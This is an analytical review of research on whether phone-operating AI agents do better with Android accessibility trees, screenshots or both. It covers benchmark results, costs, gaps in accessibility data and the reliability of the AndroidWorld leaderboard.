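This formula is somewhat too cautious because it treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. Both versions of M3A faced the same tasks, so a more sensitive test counts only the tasks where they disagreed. With GPT-4 Turbo, the tree-only version completed about six more tasks. If the two versions disagreed on only those six, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 3.1% (2 × ½⁶), which meets the 95% standard. If the tree-only version won seven and lost one, the probability is 7.0%, which does not. A six-to-zero split is unlikely, since M3A sometimes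 passes and sometimes fails the same task with identical details.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, M3A solved about four more tasks when it had screenshots, a lead too small to pass this test even in the best case (12.5%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved about ten more, which passes if the versions disagreed on no more than 20 tasks. This is the strongest sign in the AndroidWorld results that marked screenshots help M3A, but the totals don't show how many tasks the versions disagreed on.

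The apparent reversal between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro is also uncertain. The effect of screenshots differed between the two models by 8.6 points on AndroidWorld (standard error 8.0) and by 25.1 points on the web tasks (standard error 12.3). Only the web difference is significant at the 95% level, and barely. Both models had the same trees, so the gaps that Rawles and colleagues suspected in those trees can't be the whole explanation.

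The two versions may also differ in more than screenshots. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, rebuilt the prompts of both from the same 361 AndroidWorld screens. The prompts for choosing an action averaged 11,400 tokens in T3A, the text-only version, and 5,700 in M3A, the version with screenshots. Adding screenshots to the same text could not make the prompts shorter, so T3A's descriptions of the screen elements are probably more detailed. Some of T3A's advantage with GPT-4 Turbo could therefore come from better text rather than from leaving out screenshots.

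### Six inputs on the same saved screens

MobiBench gives a clearer comparison because it has 508 tasks and every version of the agent sees the same saved screens. Im and colleagues tested six inputs with three sizes of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general model of 2025:

- The first two inputs are text versions of the tree, one written like the HTML of a web page and the other a flat list of elements.
- A plain screenshot gives the model no help with finding elements.
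- An annotated screenshot adds elements and text that image-recognition software found, without using Android's records.
- The two hybrid inputs combine the tree with either a marked or a plain screenshot.

The rest of the agent used the simplest settings. Its history contained the model's earlier responses, and the model gave its action without written reasoning or a check.

| Input | GPT-4.1: step accuracy | Task success | Cost per task | GPT-4.1 mini: step accuracy | Task success | Cost per task |
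|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree as HTML | 73.64% | 27.17% | $0.0338 | 59.33% | 5.91% | $0.0068 |
| Tree as a list | 73.04% | 28.15% | $0.0402 | 60.03% | 4.53% | $0.0080 |
| Plain screenshot | 39.39% | 4.72% | $0.0342 | 33.49% | 2.56% | $0.0107 |
| Annotated screenshot | 69.21% | 16.14% | $0.0505 | 59.65% | 5.51% | $0.0136 |
| Marked screenshot and tree | 74.66% | 32.68% | $0.0615 | 64.51% | 10.63% | $0.0144 |
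| Plain screenshot and tree | 75.52% | 31.50% | $0.0552 | 65.53% | 15.94% | $0.0158 |

Removing the tree had by far the largest effect. GPT-4.1 completed 143 of the 508 tasks with the tree as a list and 24 with the plain screenshot. Annotating the screenshot raised its step accuracy from 39.39% to 69.21%, so the image contained much of the information the model needed, but the model could not use it unaided. The annotations supply both the positions and the text of elements, so this result doesn't show how many of the errors came from locating targets and how many from reading the screen.

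Adding a screenshot to the tree helped the smaller model more. GPT-4.1 gained 4.5 points over its better tree-only score, with a standard error of 2.9. GPT-4.1 mini gained 10.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so its gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For GPT-4.1, this benefit seems to have come mainly from recognizing when a task was finished. Im and colleagues recalculated success without counting the final step, in which the agent declares the task complete. GPT-4.1 then scored 44.89% with the HTML tree alone, 43.90% with the marked screenshot and tree, and 41.54% with the plain screenshot and tree, so screenshots no longer gave it an advantage. GPT-4.1 mini still did better with screenshots, scoring 43.50% with the marked screenshot and tree and 40.15% with the plain screenshot and tree, compared with 34.06% with either form of the tree alone.

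When the model also had the tree, marked screenshots were not consistently better than plain ones. GPT-4.1 completed only six more tasks with marked screenshots. GPT-4.1 mini did better with plain screenshots, but did better with marked ones when the final step was left out. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, completed almost no tasks with any input. Its step accuracy was 41.94% with the HTML tree alone, 38.47% with the tree and a plain screenshot, and 34.88% with the tree and a marked screenshot. Extra visual information can evidently make a weak model less accurate.

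Other parts of the agent mattered as much as the screenshot. When the agent summarized each step after seeing its result, GPT-4.1's success rate with the marked screenshot and tree rose from 32.68% to 42.72%. Im and colleagues then tuned the agent separately for phones or apps that provide no tree, which narrowed the gap between working with and without the tree but didn't close it. The agent's best scores without the tree were 26.97% with GPT-4.1 and 20.86% with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 42.72% and 32.68% with it.

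Because MobiBench includes only tasks with complete trees, these results probably overstate the tree's value in an app with missing labels or elements.

### Adding a screenshot in commercial apps

In *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in live apps with less dependable trees. Their benchmark, DailyDroid, has 75 tasks in 25 widely used apps, including Spotify, Reddit and Instagram. They used an existing agent, AutoTask, which turns the tree into simplified HTML. They ran every task once with the tree alone and once with a screenshot added, allowing up to ten steps per run, and checked the results by hand.

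| Base model | Tree-only | Tree and screenshot | Average time, tree-only | Average time with screenshot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 75 (26.7%) | 24 of 75 (32.0%) | 142 seconds | 145 seconds |
| o4-mini | 22 of 75 (29.3%) | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 205 seconds | 220 seconds |

The times are averages for successful runs. Both models did slightly better with the screenshot, but gains of four and three tasks are too small to rule out chance. In one task, the agent had to make a phone call and then hang up. With only the tree, it could not find the hang-up button, but with the screenshot it recognized the red icon and tapped it. In other tasks, the agent could see from the screenshot what to do but still failed, because the target was missing from the tree and AutoTask could tap only elements in the tree.

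That restriction limited how much the screenshot could help. With or without it, 25 of the 75 GPT-4o runs and 23 of the o4-mini runs ended early because the agent could not retrieve the app's interface properly. An agent that could also tap coordinates might have completed some of these tasks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Their finding that screenshots add little therefore applies to agents that depend on the tree to act.

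*AndroidLab* (2024) tests agents in one mode with text and in another with marked screenshots. The best score in each mode was 31.16%, which is sometimes cited as evidence that the two inputs perform equally well. However, the models also differed, since GPT-4-1106-Preview achieved the score with text and GPT-4o with marked screenshots. Training on phone tasks raised the text score of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.17% to 23.91% and that of Qwen2 7B from 4.35% to 19.57%. Because training can change scores this much, a comparison between trained models is weak evidence about the effect of input unless the text and screenshot versions had equivalent training.

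Tests on other kinds of software also found that screenshots alone were the weakest input. In *EntWorld* (2026), which covers business software, agents did best with the screenshot and tree together and worst with the screenshot alone. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers healthcare administration websites, found that the tree generally beat the screenshot, especially when the prompt included guidance about the site. Business and healthcare software differs from phone apps in layout and in the quality of its trees, so these results support the general pattern but don't show how large the gap is on Android.

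### Time and cost

Screenshots usually make an agent slower and more expensive. M3A took 56% longer per AndroidWorld task than its text-only version. On MobiBench, GPT-4.1 cost 53% more per task with the tree and a marked screenshot than with the flat list, and 82% more than with the HTML version.

An input that costs more per attempt can cost less per completed task if it prevents enough failures. Dividing MobiBench's cost per task by the success rate gives the average cost of a completed task. For GPT-4.1, this is about 12 cents with the HTML tree and 19 cents with the marked screenshot and tree. With the plain screenshot alone, it rises to about 72 cents because nearly every attempt fails. For GPT-4.1 mini, it is 11.5 cents with the HTML tree and 9.9 cents with the plain screenshot and tree.

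Zhang and colleagues found a much larger cost increase on DailyDroid. With GPT-4o, a successful task cost 9 cents with the tree and $2.46 with the screenshot added, about 26 times as much. For o4-mini the increase was about 25 times. The increases were probably this large because of the way AutoTask handled images. At the price the researchers used, $2.50 per million input tokens, $2.46 would pay for almost a million tokens, or about 170,000 for each action. Im and colleagues' agent cost about 6 cents per task with the same kind of input and GPT-4.1.

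Trees can also be long. *EntWorld* reports that the leaf nodes alone could take up tens of thousands of tokens on a business application's screen. Developers therefore shorten the tree before sending it, and their choices affect the success rate. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a method that removes repetition and marks which elements belong to a dialog box, because a flat list doesn't distinguish the dialog from the page behind it. An agent that misses the distinction may try to press a button that the dialog is blocking.

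Images are the greatest burden when the model runs on the phone itself. Dong and colleagues tested AndroidWorld with 4-billion-parameter models on a Xiaomi 17, using its neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up AI models. The emulator ran on a computer, while the model on the phone interpreted each screen and chose the action. Their agent, DroidPrefill, puts the available actions in a short lettered list. It can often choose an action from the probabilities the model gives to the letters, without having the model write out its reasoning.

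| Agent | Input | Base model | Tasks completed, of 116 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| T3A with a shortened tree | Tree | Qwen3-4B | 11 | 34.8 |
| DroidPrefill | Tree | Qwen3-4B | 27 | 5.2 |
| Screenshot-only agent | Screenshot | Qwen3-VL-4B | 13 | 16.1 |
| M3A with a shortened tree | Hybrid | Qwen3-VL-4B | 17 | 65.9 |
| DroidPrefill | Hybrid | Qwen3-VL-4B | 22 | 37.5 |

The task counts combine the published success rates for easy and harder tasks. All five agents used the same model-running software on the phone. The tree-only agents used a text model and the others used a vision-language model from the same family, so this is only an approximate test of the effect of input. The results differed in direction between agent designs, even with the same two models. M3A, which used screenshots, completed six more tasks than T3A, which did not, but DroidPrefill completed five fewer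 with screenshots than without. Both differences are small enough to have arisen by chance.

The difference in speed is much clearer. Adding screenshots made DroidPrefill about seven times slower per step. Processing a full-size screenshot took more than 80 seconds, so the researchers shrank them to 512 by 512 pixels. At that size, the Save button on the contact form described earlier would be about 26 pixels high, and small text would be hard to read. These results therefore apply to screenshots that a phone can process in a reasonable time. A model on a server could use much sharper images.

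How the tree was shortened also mattered. When Dong and colleagues replaced DroidPrefill's method with a more general one, the agent's success rate on easy tasks fell from 37.7% to 31.1%. That is a difference of four tasks, about the same as the gains from adding a screenshot on DailyDroid. Success rates can therefore differ by about this much between inputs that are both described as "tree-only".

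### Why the best input changes with the model

A screenshot-only agent has to choose the right element and then find its position. A tree-only agent gets the position from Android, but it may choose badly because the tree lacks a label or an icon. Which agent does better depends largely on the base model's grounding, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a task takes eight steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent:

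| Agent | Chooses the right element | Taps it accurately | Gets one step right | Completes eight steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-only | 92% | 100% | 92.0% | 51.3% |
| Screenshot-only, weak grounding | 97% | 80% | 77.6% | 13.1% |
| Screenshot-only, strong grounding | 97% | 98% | 95.1% | 66.7% |

Both screenshot agents understand the screen better than the tree-only agent, but the one with weak grounding performs far worse overall. With these numbers, the screenshot becomes the better input once the model taps accurately about 95% of the time. A modest improvement in grounding can therefore reverse the result, even if the model's planning and the app's tree stay the same.

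General-purpose models from 2024 were far below that level. On the mobile part of ScreenSpot, GPT-4o found fewer than a quarter of the targets, while models trained for grounding found most of them. *A11y-Compressor* likewise reports that agents working from screenshots often failed because their coordinates were imprecise. The 4.72% that MobiBench reports for GPT-4.1 is the result for a general-purpose 2025 model given a plain screenshot, and it would poorly predict the performance of a model trained to give coordinates, such as UI-TARS.

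Hybrid agents that answer with element numbers avoid most of this problem, but the input that works best for them can still change as models get better at understanding images. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed M3A's tree-only score on AndroidWorld (30.6% to 31.0%), but raised its score with marked screenshots from 25.4% to 39.7%. This comparison is approximate because AndroidWorld's step limits changed between the two tests, and M3A's tree-only score with GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 26.3% to 33.2% across three seeds.

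The controlled phone tests of 2026 used GPT-4o, o4-mini and small Qwen models, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. OS-Omni could support a newer comparison, but Shen and colleagues published only screenshot results.

Agents also now score much higher on AndroidWorld than M3A did when Rawles and colleagues compared its inputs. *Coati* (2026) describes an agent that averaged 86.5% over three runs. The paper calls its agent's access "accessibility-only", but the term refers to operating the phone without adb and doesn't establish what the model sees. An agent at that level fails about 16 of the 116 tasks, so a change of input that fixed six would remove more than a third of its failures. M3A's results are not enough to predict whether a screenshot or a tree would make that difference, because M3A failed at least 70 tasks with either input, including many that stronger agents now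 complete.

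## What accessibility trees leave out

MobiBench's screens all have complete trees, but many apps' trees have gaps. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured one kind of gap across 17.4 million elements in two Android collections. The first, Rico, contains 66,261 screens that researchers captured in 2017 from more than 9,300 free apps. The second is AndroidControl, the recorded benchmark from 2024. The study used half of its files, covering 49,822 screens from about 700 apps.

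### How many elements lack a description

The audit counts content descriptions, the short names that developers write for elements that show no text. It covers elements that Android marks as visible and that have a positive area. An element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. Containers and web views are exempt.

On the contact form described earlier, the star lacks the description it needs. The Save button doesn't need one because it shows a word. The rule misses two other faults on the form. The field containing "Maria" passes because it shows text, even though its caption is missing from the tree. The audit can't count the hand-drawn camera button because the button has no node. A screen can therefore have full coverage in this audit even when controls are missing from its tree.

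| Elements that need a description | Have one in Rico (2017) | Have one in AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable text elements that are empty | 4.09% | 45.52% |
| Other | 26.63% | 38.91% |
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |

Input controls (text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers) are the least likely to have descriptions in both collections. A screen reader can also announce a field's hint text, but counting hints raises AndroidControl's figure only to 30.99%. Rico's data does not include hints. Some of the remaining controls have a separate label or a child element with text, so an agent may still have a name for a control without a description. The rule also requires a description for every image, even purely decorative ones. For both reasons, the audit overstates how much useful information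 is missing.

By the audit's totals, AndroidControl has descriptions for a higher percentage of the elements that need one than Rico does. It still averages more missing descriptions per screen, 12.5 compared with Rico's 6.2, because its trees list nearly four times as many of these elements.

To check the classification, the two researchers independently coded 300 elements by hand, without seeing each other's answers or the program's. They agreed on the description status of 93.3%. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

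```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa between the human raters was 0.91 for description status and 0.96 for element type, where 1 is perfect agreement. The program, which produced all the published results, agreed with each rater at 0.95 or higher. This shows that the program applies the rule consistently, but not that every element it flags needs a description. More than half of the disagreements about status were about whether an element needed one.

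Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not read the 39.5-point difference between the collections as improvement over time, because the collections also differ in their apps, capture methods and Android versions. AndroidControl's apps had to support task demonstrations, so they were probably better maintained than Rico's broad sample. The difference ranged from 29.6 to 40.2 points under five versions of the rule, including one that discounted placeholder descriptions such as "image" or "button". The difference between the datasets is therefore robust, but measuring change over time would require capturing the same apps in the same way in both years.

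An app's rating doesn't predict the quality of its accessibility tree. In Rico, coverage was 17.61% in apps rated above 4.5 and 19.38% in those rated below 3.5.

### The controls that demonstrations use

AndroidControl records where each demonstrator tapped, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the tapped elements with the others on the same screens. Among tappable graphics without text, 70.0% of those that demonstrators tapped had descriptions, compared with 61.0% of the rest. About 5.5 points of this 9.0-point difference arose because demonstrators tapped more on screens with better-described icons. The other 3.5 points came from which icons they chose within a screen.

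This selection effect could make a tree-only agent look better on AndroidControl than it would be in everyday use. The size of the benefit depends on how much the agent relies on descriptions. Suppose that it picks the right icon 95% of the time when the icon has a description and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that a task needs two such taps and that the agent gets everything else right:

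| Icons the task needs | Share with descriptions | Correct taps | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Like those in the demonstrations | 70.0% | 81.5% | 66.4% |
| Less well described, by the within-screen difference | 66.4% | 79.9% | 63.8% |
| Like the other icons on those screens | 61.0% | 77.4% | 60.0% |

With these hypothetical accuracies, the agent would complete up to 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks in everyday use than on the benchmark. Even if an agent always succeeded with described icons and always failed with the rest, its accuracy per tap would fall by only nine points. Missing descriptions within the benchmark are a larger problem for tree-only agents, since 30% of the icons that demonstrators used had none.

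The audit doesn't prove that AndroidControl scores are too high. For that to be true, everyday tasks would have to use poorly described icons more often than the demonstrations did, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had no data on this. Developers may take the most care over the controls people use most, so everyday tasks may also use well-described icons more often. An agent can sometimes infer an icon's purpose from its neighbours. The audit measured only human demonstrations, so it can't be used to correct any agent's score on AndroidControl or AndroidWorld.

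### Why larger parts of a screen go missing

**Custom drawing.** If an app draws its own controls, as a game might, the developer has to build a second, virtual tree to describe them. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeProvider*, the developer's code must create a node for each item, set its position on the screen and carry out its actions. The hand-drawn calendar described earlier would need a node for every day.

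**Web content.** The virtual tree that Chrome builds also covers web pages inside other apps, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich go too far in exempting web views on the grounds that they hide their contents from the tree. However, according to Chromium, Chrome builds this tree only when an accessibility service requests it, and tailors it to the services that are running. A password manager, for example, may need only form fields. Two agents could therefore receive different trees for the same page.

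The tree can also omit the source of web text. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, tested a page with a second document embedded from a different address. The accessibility fields they inspected identified the app displaying the page but not which document each piece of text came from. An agent could not use those fields to check whether a sentence came from the page itself or from an embedded advertisement.

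**Off-screen and outdated nodes.** Chrome marks most elements as visible even after the user has scrolled past them, so that screen-reader users can jump between headings. A separate "offscreen" field records whether an element is actually off the screen. If an agent's code ignores that field, the model may choose a button that is no longer on the screen. Chrome also stores nodes for reuse. When a service requests a stored node, Chrome updates its position but not every other field, so some of its information can be outdated.

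*The Metamorphosis* (2022) reports that UIAutomator, an Android testing tool, drops components that are transparent, invisible or outside the screen. An app's recorded tree therefore depends partly on how researchers captured it. *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (2022) found that existing datasets of captured layouts also contain invalid objects and unreliable element types.

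An agent's own interface can hide parts of an app from it. *Coati* describes an overlay that shows the agent's progress on top of the app. When the overlay could receive touches, Android treated everything beneath it as invisible, and the tree kept only 2 of 63 nodes. Letting touches pass through the overlay brought the count back up to 62.

**Large trees.** The AndroidControl trees average about 221 nodes per screen, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich excluded 38% of those nodes because they were invisible or had no area. A web page can have thousands of nodes. Shortening a large tree can remove controls the agent needs. Ramineni and colleagues cite a web agent that cuts the tree off at a fixed number of tokens. With a cut-off like this, the model doesn't receive a button that comes later in the tree, even though Android has recorded it.

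Android lets apps hide sensitive parts of a screen from some accessibility services, because malware can use these services to read passwords and press buttons. According to Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security*, a service that has not declared itself an accessibility tool can neither read nor operate an element marked as sensitive. Android Developers recommends this protection for login pages, payments and personal or financial data. Google allows only services designed to help people with disabilities to declare themselves accessibility tools, so a general-purpose phone agent does not qualify.

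Android 17 restricts access further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, a set of stricter security settings. Only verified accessibility tools can then use the accessibility service (Lee, 2026, *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe*). An agent installed as an ordinary app would lose the accessibility tree for every app and could not tap through the service. AndroidWorld's apps need no login, so its scores are weak evidence of how often agents would meet such restrictions.

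### What a screenshot can repair

| Gap in the tree | Does adding a screenshot help? |
|---|---|
| Icon or field without a name | Usually, if the model recognizes the icon or can see a caption |
| Drawn control without a node | Yes, but the agent must be able to tap a coordinate |
| Visible element lost in capture or shortening | Yes, with the same condition |
| Off-screen element marked as visible | Partly. The image shows what is on the screen now but nothing further down |
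| Outdated node | Only if the screenshot is more recent |
| Unknown source of embedded web text | No. The image may show a border or an "Ad" label, but neither proves the source |
| Element hidden from accessibility services | Sometimes, if the agent can capture the screen and tap without the service |
| Window that blocks screen capture | No |

*Coati* tested how well a vision model could recover elements from images of 14 screens. Ten of the screens came from canvas, Flutter (a toolkit that draws its own interface), video or streaming apps. The model listed 51.7% of the elements and gave a tap position inside the correct element for 26.4%. Adding text recognition raised these figures to 63.7% and 32.0%. Coati therefore uses positions from the accessibility tree whenever it can.

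Coati completed tasks even when it recovered elements poorly. On a OnePlus phone, it succeeded in all 12 runs of two tasks in a custom-drawn app with no accessibility tree. A task needs only a few of the elements on a screen, and Coati's reasoning model can look at the screenshot directly. The weak element lists may still have slowed Coati down. In the task that involved typing, it averaged 16.3 steps when a faster model chose most actions from a list of elements, compared with 7.7 when the reasoning model chose every action.

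### From missing information to failed tasks

An audit can show which kinds of information are missing and where, but not how many tasks fail as a result, because an undescribed send button can end a task while many undescribed decorations may do no harm. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a link between descriptions and the length of demonstrations, but found none once they measured descriptions on the first screen inside the app. This is weak evidence about agents that see only the tree, because the demonstrators could see the icons.

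Some DailyDroid runs ended early because AutoTask could not retrieve an app's interface properly, which is more direct evidence of harm. These failures may have had several causes, so they do not show how often missing descriptions make an agent fail.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose reporting agents' success separately for targets with and without descriptions. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) makes a similar split for tasks on Mac computers. Its tool gives an agent accessibility data first, then recognized text, then visual information. The tool raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks with useful accessibility data and from 27.8% to 33.3% on tasks with limited data. Without the tool, Codex already scored 17 points lower on the second group, so those tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to accessibility data.

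Removing descriptions from a complete tree and repeating the same tasks would avoid this problem. Researchers would also need to record why each attempt failed, as Liu and colleagues do. In their logs, they distinguish between targets that were missing from the agent's input, targets that the software filtered out, and targets that the agent selected correctly but operated in the wrong way. Only the first two are gaps in what the agent could see.

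## Comparisons between different agents and the AndroidWorld leaderboard

Most published scores can be used to compare whole agents, but not the same agent with different inputs. Two agents may differ in base model, prompt, memory and number of attempts, so a gap between their scores may have little to do with whether they read a screenshot or the accessibility tree. However, these scores cover many more agents than the controlled comparisons, including much stronger ones.

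### Five agents on the same 100 tasks

*MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested five agents on 100 tasks in ten simple open-source apps. Each task has a short program that inspects the elements on the screen. Some results don't show there, so the program can also detect events such as a press of the Save button. It checks throughout the run and records a success as soon as the right state appears, even if the agent then carries on.

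| Agent | Input | Success rate | Successes after which the agent didn't stop in time | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AppAgent | Marked screenshot and notes on elements | 40% | 40% | 26.1 |
| AutoDroid | Screen elements as text | 27% | 1% | 4.9 |
| MobileAgent | Screenshot, with text and icon recognition | 26% | 31% | 15.9 |
| AndroidArena | Screen elements as compressed text | 22% | 33% | 18.6 |
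| CogAgent | Plain screenshot | 8% | 4% | 6.8 |

AppAgent ranked first, but it had explored the apps beforehand. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead to this exploration. That is plausible, since notes from exploring added 24.4 points in AppAgent's own tests, but Wang and colleagues did not run AppAgent without its notes.

CogAgent's score of 8% is weak evidence about screenshots in general. The researchers compressed its 18-billion-parameter model to fit on one graphics card and gave it no history of earlier steps, and an agent that can't remember what it has done would struggle with any input.

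AutoDroid used GPT-3.5, an older text model, yet scored higher than some agents that used GPT-4V. Wang and colleagues conclude that the text on the screen holds the most important information for these tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because AutoDroid beat MobileAgent by only one task, and AndroidArena, which also reads text, did worse than both. AutoDroid also ran on Android 9 because some of its software did not support newer versions, while the other agents ran on Android 14.

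The scoring rule helped AppAgent more than AutoDroid. AppAgent reached the right state in 40 tasks but failed to stop in time in 40% of them, so it both succeeded and stopped correctly in about 24, compared with about 27 for AutoDroid. AutoDroid would have ranked slightly ahead if agents had been required to recognize when they had finished. Its weakness was stopping too early, which it did in 93% of its failures.

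The agents may not have had the same step limit either. The paper gives the limit as twice the minimum number of steps for each task, but also reports that successful runs averaged 3.1 times the minimum for AutoDroid and 2.4 times for CogAgent, which that limit would not allow. Either the limit did not apply equally to all agents or the researchers counted some agents' steps differently.

The step limit affected easy tasks most. On a one-step task, an agent could take only one extra step, so a single mistake was hard to correct. AppAgent did better on medium tasks, which need three to five steps, than on easy ones.

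### AppAgent and M3A

MobileAgentBench tested five agents, including AppAgent, but not M3A or its tree-only variant, T3A. The published scores of AppAgent and M3A do not show which agent is better, because they come from different tasks. With notes from its own exploration, AppAgent completed 73.3% of the 45 tasks in its original paper but 40% of those in MobileAgentBench. M3A completed 25.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and marked screenshots. Since AppAgent's score differed by 33 points between two sets of tasks, a similar difference between agents tested on different benchmarks could come entirely from the tasks.

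Even on the same tasks, comparing AppAgent with M3A would not isolate the effect of input. Both agents are hybrids, and they differ in other ways that are at least as likely to matter: AppAgent uses notes from exploration, while M3A assesses each action in a separate step, has general advice in its prompt and can open an app by name. To find out which of these matters, researchers would have to run both agents with the same base model and step limit, then add or remove AppAgent's notes and M3A's assessments one at a time.

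Papers also sometimes report M3A's best score with the wrong input. In the introduction to the AndroidWorld paper, Rawles and colleagues present M3A as a multimodal agent and give its score as 30.6%, but that is the score of its tree-only variant, as the leaderboard correctly shows. Listing 30.6% as the score of a hybrid agent overstates the hybrid's result with GPT-4 Turbo by 5.2 points.

### From 30.6% to 97.4%

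AndroidWorld's leaderboard is a public spreadsheet where developers submit their scores. It lists each agent's base model, "screen representation" and success rate on the first attempt. In a version whose newest entries date from January 2026, 40 entries have a first-attempt success rate. The table below shows the entries that set a new high when they appeared, excluding later updates to older entries.

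| Released | Agent | Input | Base model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| May 2024 | AndroidWorld's reference agent | Tree-only | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% |
| December 2024 | Aria-UI with a planner | Screenshot-only | GPT-4o and Aria-UI | 44.8% |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | Screenshot-only | UI-TARS, 72 billion parameters | 46.6% |
| March 2025 | V-Droid | Tree-only | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 59.5% |
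| May 2025 | Seed1.5-VL | Hybrid | Seed1.5-VL | 62.1% |
| June 2025 | JT-GUIAgent-V2 | Screenshot-only | Not given | 67.2% |
| August 2025 | Finalrun | Hybrid | GPT-5 | 76.7% |
| October 2025 | AGI-0 | Screenshot-only | Not given | 97.4% |

The record moved back and forth among agents using the three types of input. By the end of 2025, four agents had scored above 90%. AGI-0 and AskUI's agent (94.8%) used only screenshots, while DroidRun and mobile-use (both 91.4%) also used the accessibility tree. Agents can therefore reach the top of this benchmark with screenshots alone. AGI-0 completed seven more tasks than DroidRun, which is too small a difference to show that adding the tree lowers an agent's score.

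Taken as a whole, the leaderboard seems to show that tree-only agents are much worse. However, the newest tree-only entries date from April 2025, before most of the rise. Among the entries released by then, tree-only and screenshot-only agents had almost the same median score:

| Input | Entries | Best score | Median, all entries | Median, released by April 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-only | 4 | 59.5% | 45.4% | 45.4% (4 entries) |
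| Screenshot-only | 28 | 97.4% | 66.8% | 44.0% (7 entries) |
| Hybrid | 8 | 91.4% | 78.0% | No entries |

Screenshot-only agents pulled ahead on the leaderboard after developers stopped submitting tree-only ones. Developers may have stopped because they expected screenshots to work better, or because new models had better vision and it was natural to use it. Some newer benchmarks also accept only screenshots. Nobody submitted a tree-only agent using the models of late 2025, so the leaderboard can't show how one would have scored.

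The hybrid agents have the highest median score, but this is also weak evidence that combining the inputs helps. All eight hybrid entries appeared in May 2025 or later, while the screenshot-only group includes earlier agents whose low scores pull its median down.

### Agents with the same base model

Seven ranked entries used GPT-4o, so comparing them with each other removes one of the largest differences between agents. Several of them combined it with a smaller model that found positions on the screen.

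| Agent | Input | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| GUI-Explorer | Hybrid | 47.4% |
| AndroidGen | Tree-only | 46.8% |
| Aria-UI with a planner | Screenshot-only | 44.8% |
| UGround with a planner | Screenshot-only | 44.0% |
| Mirage-1 | Screenshot-only | 42.2% |
| Ponder & Press | Screenshot-only | 34.5% |
| EcoAgent | Screenshot-only | 27.6% |

The best agents for each input type score within 2.6 points of each other, or three tasks. The five screenshot-only agents differ by up to 17.2 points. With this base model, agent design therefore made a larger difference than input type, at least among the agents that developers chose to submit.

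These scores look inconsistent with MobiBench, where GPT-4.1 did far worse with a plain screenshot than with the tree. The difference is probably due to grounding, since GPT-4.1 had to produce the coordinates itself on MobiBench, while Aria-UI, UGround and Mirage-1 all used a model trained for it.

The seven agents still differ in their prompts, memory and training data, and include only one hybrid and one tree-only agent. Their scores are consistent with the three inputs being about equally good for agents of this generation, but also with a difference of ten points in either direction.

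### What else changed

Some developers raised their scores considerably without changing the input. DroidRun rose from 63.0% to 78.4% in September 2025 and reached 91.4% within three weeks. According to the note on the September update, the agent now used GPT-5 for reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro for acting, and still combined the accessibility tree with screenshots. DroidRun's gain of 28.4 points is larger than any effect of adding screenshots in the controlled comparisons.

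The code around the model can matter as much as the model. Tian and colleagues' agent, AgentProg, scored 78.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of UI-TARS. In the same researchers' tests, M3A scored 39.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked screenshots and no second model. AgentProg works from screenshots without the tree, but its different way of managing a task and its grounding model explain its higher score much better than the lack of a tree does.

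The leaderboard distinguishes between a "model", which chooses an action with a relatively simple prompt, and an "AI agent", which makes several model calls or adds features such as memory and planning. The seven highest entries are all AI agents. Mobile-use, for example, combines Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nano. The highest single-model entry is AutoGLM-Mobile, a hybrid with 9 billion parameters, at 80.2%. Its developers raised its score from 75.8% by adding pretraining data and training on full-resolution images.

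Training on the benchmark's own material can also raise a score. V-Droid has the best tree-only score, 59.5%, followed by AndroidGen at 46.8%. But according to the note beside V-Droid's entry, its training data consists of apps and tasks from AndroidWorld. An agent trained this way can learn where the buttons are in those apps, and it may do much worse in others. V-Droid's score is therefore weak evidence of how well tree-only agents can perform.

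The leaderboard has no column for the step limit, although Zhang's tests of ScopeAct showed that an agent can gain more than ten points by ignoring the official limits. The input column is also coarse. "Screenshot + A11y tree" could describe an agent that reads a full list of elements or one that uses the tree only to draw numbered boxes.

A statistical model could try to adjust for release date, base model and the number of models per agent, but 40 entries, only four of them tree-only, would be too few. The base models of several of the best agents are undisclosed, and adjustment could not make up for the lack of tree-only agents from late 2025.

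### How reliable the entries are

Developers test their own agents and submit the results to the AndroidWorld leaderboard, a spreadsheet that includes a warning that nobody independently verifies them. Nearly all entries come from a single run. First and second place differ by three tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce.

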